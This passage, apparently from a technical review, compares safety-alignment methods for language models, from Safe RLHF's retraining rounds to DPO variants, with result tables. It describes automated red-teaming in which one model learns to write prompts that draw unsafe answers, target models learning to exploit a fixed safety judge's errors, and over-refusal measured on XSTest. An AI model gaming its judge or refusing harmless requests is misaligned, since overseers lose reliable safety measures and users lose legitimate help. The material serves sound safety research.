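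$$\frac{(H_A-H_B)+(H_C-H_D)}{2}$$

For example, if the four rates were 12%, 10%, 9% and 4%, the new cost model would lower the rate by 4.5 percentage points on average, and the new prompts would lower it by 3.5. The new cost model would lower it by six points with the new prompts and three with the old ones.

Holding the cost limit fixed is difficult because the same score, such as −3, can indicate different levels of harm under different cost models. Researchers should first retrain the round-one cost model with the regularization used in round two. They could then use both models to score the same human-labelled answers, and choose a limit for each model that corresponds to the same share of harmful answers.

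The possible results would have quite different meanings:

| Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|
| The new cost model reduces harm with both sets of prompts | Retraining contributed to the gains |
| The new prompts reduce harm with both cost models | Finding new prompts contributed, and the old cost model could still score the answers usefully |
| Only policy D improves | The new prompts and new labels work only together |
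| All four improve on Beaver-v1 by the same amount | More training or the other shared settings explain the gain |
| A and B score better on the old cost model but people find them more harmful | The old cost model had gone stale |

If the new cost model did better, the improvement could come from either the newer answers or the newer prompts, because it was trained on Beaver-v1's answers to the round-two prompts. Separating the two would require labelling Beaver-v1's answers to the round-one prompts, which would cost about $23,000 for a full round at the project's average price.

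Researchers could test pooled data without new labels by adding a cost model fitted to the data from rounds one and two. For a similar test of round three, they could start from Beaver-v2 and use PKU-Alignment's released *beaver-7b-unified-cost*, which uses data from all three rounds. If the pooled model did as well as the newest one, there would be little reason to discard old data. A single run from Alpaca-7B with the unified models would show whether the repeated reinforcement learning was needed.

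Each combination should be run several times with different random seeds. Pandit and colleagues argue that continually adjusting λ makes training unstable, and Wolf and colleagues found that runs with some seeds over-optimized so badly that later rounds could not repair them. If the harmful share varied between seeds with a standard deviation of three percentage points, the difference between two single runs would have a standard error of 4.2 points, which could easily hide a real five-point improvement. Five runs of each combination would reduce the standard error to 1.9 points.

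An independent team should write the test attacks without knowing how each policy was trained. Attacks that succeed against one policy can make the others look better, so the team should spend equal time attacking each policy and then test every policy on all the attacks. People should judge the answers, because the cost models are part of what the team is testing. The test also needs ordinary requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous, because a policy could otherwise score best by refusing everything.

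The experiment is practical by the standards of the original project. Each round took Dai and colleagues 10 to 20 hours on a server with eight A800 graphics processors, so 20 runs would take roughly one to two and a half weeks on the same machine. With 400 attack prompts, people would have to label 8,000 answers for safety, fewer than half as many as in one Beaver round. The policies and scoring models are public, and the conference archive has the prompts, labels and code.

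## Do later methods still gather new data and retrain in rounds?

Most methods that followed Safe RLHF do not gather new data and retrain in rounds. They usually keep separate signals for helpfulness and safety, but train once on answers from an older model. Some researchers still train in rounds, but they use one model to attack another and a fixed classifier instead of crowdworkers. None of the papers discussed here describes retraining a cost model on answers from the policy it helped train.

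### Fitting the policy directly to labelled pairs

Most of the single-pass methods build on direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced in 2023. With a KL penalty of strength $\beta$, the ideal policy for a reward $R$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta)$. Rearranging gives

$$R(y,x)=\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

The term $Z(x)$ depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when two answers to that prompt are compared. Putting the rest into the Bradley–Terry formula gives a loss that needs no reward model:

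$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

Training makes the preferred answer $y_w$ more likely relative to the other answer, $y_l$. It doesn't use PPO, and the policy doesn't generate any answers during training.

DPO handles one kind of preference, so a safety method has to combine the helpfulness and harm labels. In *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) kept a reward model and a cost model to do this. Their method, C-DPO, relabels the existing pairs according to $R-\lambda C$, runs DPO, estimates the new policy's average cost and adjusts $\lambda$. It can repeat these steps, but it doesn't retrain the cost model.

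They compared the results on 2,000 BeaverTails prompts, with five answers to each:

| Model | Average reward | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, fine-tuned | 1.78 | 10.63 ± 19.72 |
| Ordinary DPO | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 |
| C-DPO, λ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 |
| C-DPO, λ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 |

Liu and colleagues prefer λ = 0.4 because it gives the most reward while keeping the average cost within the limit of zero. But limiting only the average still allows many answers to have positive costs. If the ± figures are standard deviations and the costs are roughly normally distributed, about 49% of the λ = 0.4 policy's answers have positive costs, compared with 13% for Beaver-v1. The reward comparison is also uneven, because C-DPO started from Llama 2 and Beaver-v1 from the older LLaMA.

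### Helpfulness first, then safety

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* does without scoring models altogether. Its method, SACPO, relies on the fact that the ideal constrained policy splits into two factors:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_R(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lambda^*C(y,x)}{\beta}\right)$$

Here $\pi_R$ is the ideal policy for helpfulness alone. Developers can therefore run DPO on the helpfulness rankings, then run it again on the harm rankings, using the first result as the reference model and $\beta/\lambda$ in place of $\beta$. The order makes no difference in theory, but it sometimes did in practice, especially when safety came first and the weight on the second stage was high.

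SACPO still needs a value for $\lambda$. A variant avoids repeated training by averaging the weights of two models, one trained only for helpfulness and the other trained for helpfulness and then very strongly for safety. Changing the proportions brings the result closer to one model or the other.

The SACPO researchers started from the same Alpaca-7B as Dai and colleagues and used a public set of about 30,000 comparisons. They describe these conditions as equal to Beaver-v1's and less favourable than those of Beaver-v2 and Beaver-v3. GPT-4 rated their better versions as more helpful and less harmful than the Beaver models. If that result is right, a different training algorithm can make up for two missing rounds of data.

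The test was small, with 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 red-team prompts for safety. At a win rate of 80%, 83 prompts give a margin of error of about nine points. But using separate prompts for each quality improved on Dai and colleagues' evaluation. The SACPO researchers had noticed that when GPT-4 judged both helpfulness and safety on red-team prompts, it rated Beaver-v2 as more helpful than they did.

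The algorithm changed as well, so this comparison doesn't show that new data is useless. Running SACPO on the data from all three Beaver rounds would test whether it is.

### Finding the weight before training

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization*, calculate the weight on safety, $\lambda$, before training. They sample answers from the starting model, score them once, and use the scores to find the best $\lambda$. They then train the model once with that weight fixed. In their illustration, they drew 128 answers from Alpaca-7B for each of 1,000 prompts and scored them with the round-one Beaver cost model, which they didn't retrain.

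Their constraint requires the new policy to be safer than the starting model by a chosen margin, whereas Safe RLHF's sets an absolute limit. Any constant that the cost model adds to the scores of all answers to a prompt then cancels out, so harm rankings are enough and safety labels are optional. But if the starting model is very harmful, a policy can improve on it by the required margin and still be harmful.

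The calculation assumes that the starting model's answers are informative about the final policy. It weights each sampled answer by $\exp(s/\beta)$, where $s$ is the answer's combined score. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Dai and colleagues used, an answer that scores one point higher than another gets about 22,000 times the weight. One answer out of 128 could then determine the estimate for a prompt.

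### One target for each kind of pair

Bi-factorial preference optimization (BFPO), the method that Zhang and colleagues proposed, uses helpfulness rankings and safety labels to set a target for each pair. A positive target favours the more helpful answer, and a negative one favours the less helpful answer:

| More helpful answer | Less helpful answer | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | +1 |
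| Safe | Safe | +0.5 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | −0.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | −1 |

When both answers are unsafe, BFPO favours the less helpful one, on the assumption that a detailed crime plan is worse than a vague one. This preference partly replaces the harm ranking. The loss penalizes the squared difference between the policy's preference for one answer over the other and a multiple of the target.

Zhang and colleagues set their results beside two models that went through several rounds:

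| Model | Data size listed | Rounds | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Average safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver-v3 | 300,000 | 3 | 1.00 | 71.80 |
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 1 million | 6 | 7.60 | 73.80 |
| BFPO | 30,000 | 1 | 13.33 | 77.16 |

The table makes BFPO look more efficient than it is. The three Beaver rounds produced about 95,000 comparisons, not 300,000, and BFPO trained on 30,000 helpfulness examples as well as 30,000 safety examples. BFPO also started from Mistral-7B, a newer and stronger model. Ordinary DPO on helpfulness data alone gave Mistral an AlpacaEval score of 10.99, so most of BFPO's lead over Beaver-v3 on ordinary requests probably comes from the starting model.

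BFPO did well for a single pass on public data. On the tests that asked for harmful text, 95.24% of its answers were harmless, compared with an average of 91.23% for Beaver-v3.

### SafeDPO

*SafeDPO* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026), first posted in 2025, makes the smallest change to DPO. It starts with pairs of answers ranked by helpfulness. If the more helpful answer is safe, the pair stays the same. If only the less helpful answer is safe, the method swaps the two so that the safe one is preferred. If both are unsafe, it discards the pair.

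Kim and colleagues derive these rules from the strict version of the Safe RLHF problem, in which no answer may be harmful. They give every unsafe answer a reward of minus infinity, so any safe answer is preferred to an unsafe one. They also add a margin $\Delta$ to the loss for mixed pairs, which pushes the two answers' probabilities further apart. *BSO* (2026) calls the margin a heuristic because it doesn't follow from the original problem. Kim and colleagues prove that it leaves the ideal policy unchanged, which makes sense because that policy already gives unsafe answers zero probability.

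SafeDPO discards pairs in which both answers are unsafe, so it loses more data when the answers come from a harmful model. It would discard 44% of the comparisons from the first Beaver round but only 6% from the third. If every labelled answer to a prompt is unsafe, that prompt contributes nothing to SafeDPO's training.

Kim and colleagues trained SafeDPO and their own version of Safe RLHF from the same starting model, using about 27,000 comparisons. Five people judged two answers from each model to 100 questions. In a separate test, GPT-5.1 judged answers to the 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts in XSTest.

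| | Safe RLHF | SafeDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Safety score from people | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| Helpfulness score from people | 0.497 | 0.499 |
| Safe XSTest prompts wrongly refused | 3.2% | 12.4% |
| Harmless answers to unsafe XSTest prompts | 84.5% | 100% |

The human scores are too close to rank the methods. On XSTest, SafeDPO gave 31 fewer harmful answers but refused 23 more safe prompts. Whether that is better depends on how much the developer minds each kind of mistake. SACPO's released model refused 2.4% of the safe prompts and answered 86% of the unsafe ones harmlessly, which is close to Safe RLHF's results.

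This is also the closest thing to an XSTest result for Beaver, and it suggests that Safe RLHF doesn't necessarily cause many false refusals. But Kim and colleagues ran only one round, without the stricter cost limit or the red-team prompts used for Beaver-v3, so their results provide little evidence about whether SafeDPO could replace all three rounds.

### What fixed data gives up

Labels on old answers can't correct a mistake that appears only after training. DPO makes this problem worse in one respect, because its loss depends only on the relative probabilities of the two labelled answers. If training halves the probability of the safe answer and divides that of the unsafe one by eight, the ratio of safe to unsafe quadruples and the loss falls. But the probability that both answers lost has gone to answers nobody labelled, and some of those could be half-refusals like the ones Dai and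 colleagues found in Beaver-v1.

A policy can also fit the labelled pairs too closely. *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that severe overfitting still limits DPO's safety performance, and traces it to models learning unequally from the two answers in a pair. *Suan* (2026) describes an earlier remedy, identity preference optimization, which stops the gap between the answers from growing without limit. Such changes may help a policy generalize from old data, but they add no information about new failures.

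Safe RLHF avoids part of the problem even within a single round, because its cost model scores answers that the current policy writes. Chittepu and colleagues trained Llama 3.2 3B with Safe RLHF and with SafeDPO, and Safe RLHF balanced helpfulness and harmlessness better in evaluations by both the Beaver unified models and GPT-4o-mini. This is some evidence for letting the policy generate answers during training, though the two methods also use different labels and losses. It isn't evidence for collecting new human labels, since neither method collected any.

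Zhang and colleagues tested a cheaper way to get fresh data. They had Zephyr, a chat model based on Mistral, answer 9,000 harmful prompts twice. A classifier identified the harmful answers, another model ranked the answers by helpfulness, and about 1,500 prompts remained for training. Training on these with BFPO raised Zephyr's share of harmless answers from 62.94% to 88.79% and also increased its helpfulness score.

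Reinforcement learning with a public reward model reached only 65.02% on the same prompts. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the reward model couldn't distinguish Zephyr's good answers from its bad ones well enough, and argue that a safety reward model needs unsafe answers from the model being trained. They didn't train such a reward model to check. They also didn't compare the 1,500 new examples with 1,500 old ones, so the experiment shows that a small amount of new data can be useful, but not that it was useful because it was new.

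### Rounds without crowdworkers

Diao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SEAS*, kept the rounds and automated the work that people did for Beaver. They trained two models based on Llama 3 8B, one to write attacks and the other to resist them. Each of the three rounds worked as follows:

1. The attacking model wrote five prompts for each of 5,000 sets of examples, and the target model answered each prompt five times.
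2. Llama Guard 2, a safety classifier from Meta, labelled the 125,000 answers.
3. DPO trained the attacking model to prefer prompts that had produced unsafe answers.
4. DPO trained the target model to prefer its safe answers over its unsafe ones, using 2,000 safety pairs mixed with general data.

Attacks in the project's own test set succeeded 62.20% of the time before training and 7.00% after three rounds. On BeaverTails prompts, the rate fell from 24.86% to 5.14%. False refusals on XSTest stayed about the same.

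Those figures come from fixed sets of prompts. The results look quite different when the attacking model can keep improving:

| Attacking model | Success before the target trained on its attacks | Success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Initial | 54.89% | 16.44% |
| After round one | 59.02% | 14.55% |
| After round two | 51.47% | 24.92% |
| After round three | 73.97% | Not tested |

Each round fixed most of the weaknesses it had found, but the next attacking model found more. The final target was much safer on ordinary tests but was still not hard to attack. Beaver-v3 may have the same problem, since it never went through a fourth round.

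Diao and colleagues also tried something that the Beaver team did not. They took the data from all three rounds and trained the original target on it in a single pass:

| | Before training | After round one | After round three | All data in one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack success, own test set | 62.20% | 21.35% | 7.00% | 26.75% |
| Attack success, BeaverTails | 24.86% | 7.14% | 5.14% | 16.57% |
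| General ability, MT-Bench | 7.09 | 7.46 | 7.45 | 6.28 |

This is the most direct evidence here that training in rounds can be better than training once on the same data. However, the single pass also did worse than round one alone, even though it included that round's data, so something besides the missing rounds must have gone wrong.

The data mixture may partly explain this, since safety pairs made up about 22% of the data in round one but only 15% of the combined data. A model trained on the general data alone scored just 6.06 on MT-Bench and became slightly easier to attack. The later safety pairs also came from safer targets, so they may have contained answers that the original model rarely gave. A single pass with better settings might have closed much of the gap.

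### When the judge stays the same

The SEAS results support collecting new answers, but they don't show whether retraining the judge helps, because Llama Guard 2 stayed fixed throughout. Using a fixed judge is much cheaper than hiring crowdworkers and keeps the labels consistent between rounds, but it also gives the target model three rounds to learn the judge's mistakes.

If the classifier wrongly labels a harmful answer safe, DPO can use that answer as a good example. The target then gives more answers like it, and the classifier misses those too. The attacking model can also succeed by finding harmless exchanges that the classifier wrongly flags, and training on those would teach the target to avoid acceptable answers.

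The measured success rate can hide the judge's errors. If the classifier used as the judge flags 7% of answers as harmful but misses half of the harmful ones, the true rate is 14%. A second classifier would catch some of these errors, but people would need to label a sample from each round to find the mistakes both classifiers share. Those labels could also be used to retrain the judge.

Manual red-teaming still seems to have an advantage. Diao and colleagues note that Meta's Llama 3 8B Instruct, which went through extensive expert red-teaming with hundreds of thousands of examples, was still slightly safer than their final target model on all three fixed tests. It also refused more of their harmless prompts that imitated attacks in style.

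### Images and text

*Safe RLHF-V* (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025) applied the procedure to models that answer questions about images. It kept the separate reward and cost models, the safety labels and the adjustable $\lambda$. It also capped $\lambda$, because ordinary updates could make training collapse.

This later method didn't keep the rounds of data collection and retraining. Its cost model learned from answers by several existing vision-language models, and the paper describes no retraining on answers from the new policy. The cost model's data could therefore differ from the policy's answers from the start of training, rather than only as the policy changes.

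GPT-4o preferred the trained model to the original in most comparisons on the project's own test set. For Qwen2-VL-7B, the win rates were 68.9% for safety and 72.0% for helpfulness. One round can therefore improve both qualities in models that handle images, but these results don't show how much a second round would add.

The experiments suggest that a second round might need fewer labels than the first. The cost model classified answers as safe or unsafe with 66.1% accuracy when trained on 5,000 comparisons, 87.8% with 10,000, and only 89.7% with 30,000. If the same pattern held for a new policy's answers, a third of the original data would give most of the benefit.

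### Applying the limit when the model answers

Lagrangian Reward Augmentation (LARA), the method from Chittepu and colleagues, leaves the language model unchanged. In the simplest version of LARA, the model writes several answers to a prompt and a program picks the one with the highest $R-\lambda C$. The researchers choose $\lambda$ beforehand by sampling answers to a small set of prompts and searching for the value that just meets the cost limit.

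The value found for Llama 3.2 3B was 0.6. The program can pick a safe answer only if the model writes one. If 5% of the model's answers to a prompt are safe, a set of eight will contain no safe answer about two-thirds of the time.

The Beaver unified models scored LARA as more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless. Safe RLHF had the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of all the methods tested, but it required training the policy.

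Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only once, on BeaverTails. Updating it matters less for LARA than for Safe RLHF because the language model doesn't drift from its initial answers. Picking the highest-scoring answer can still favour answers that the scoring models overrate, and the risk grows with the number of answers compared. But developers who find such errors can retrain the cost model, recalculate $\lambda$ and use both immediately, without another round of reinforcement learning.
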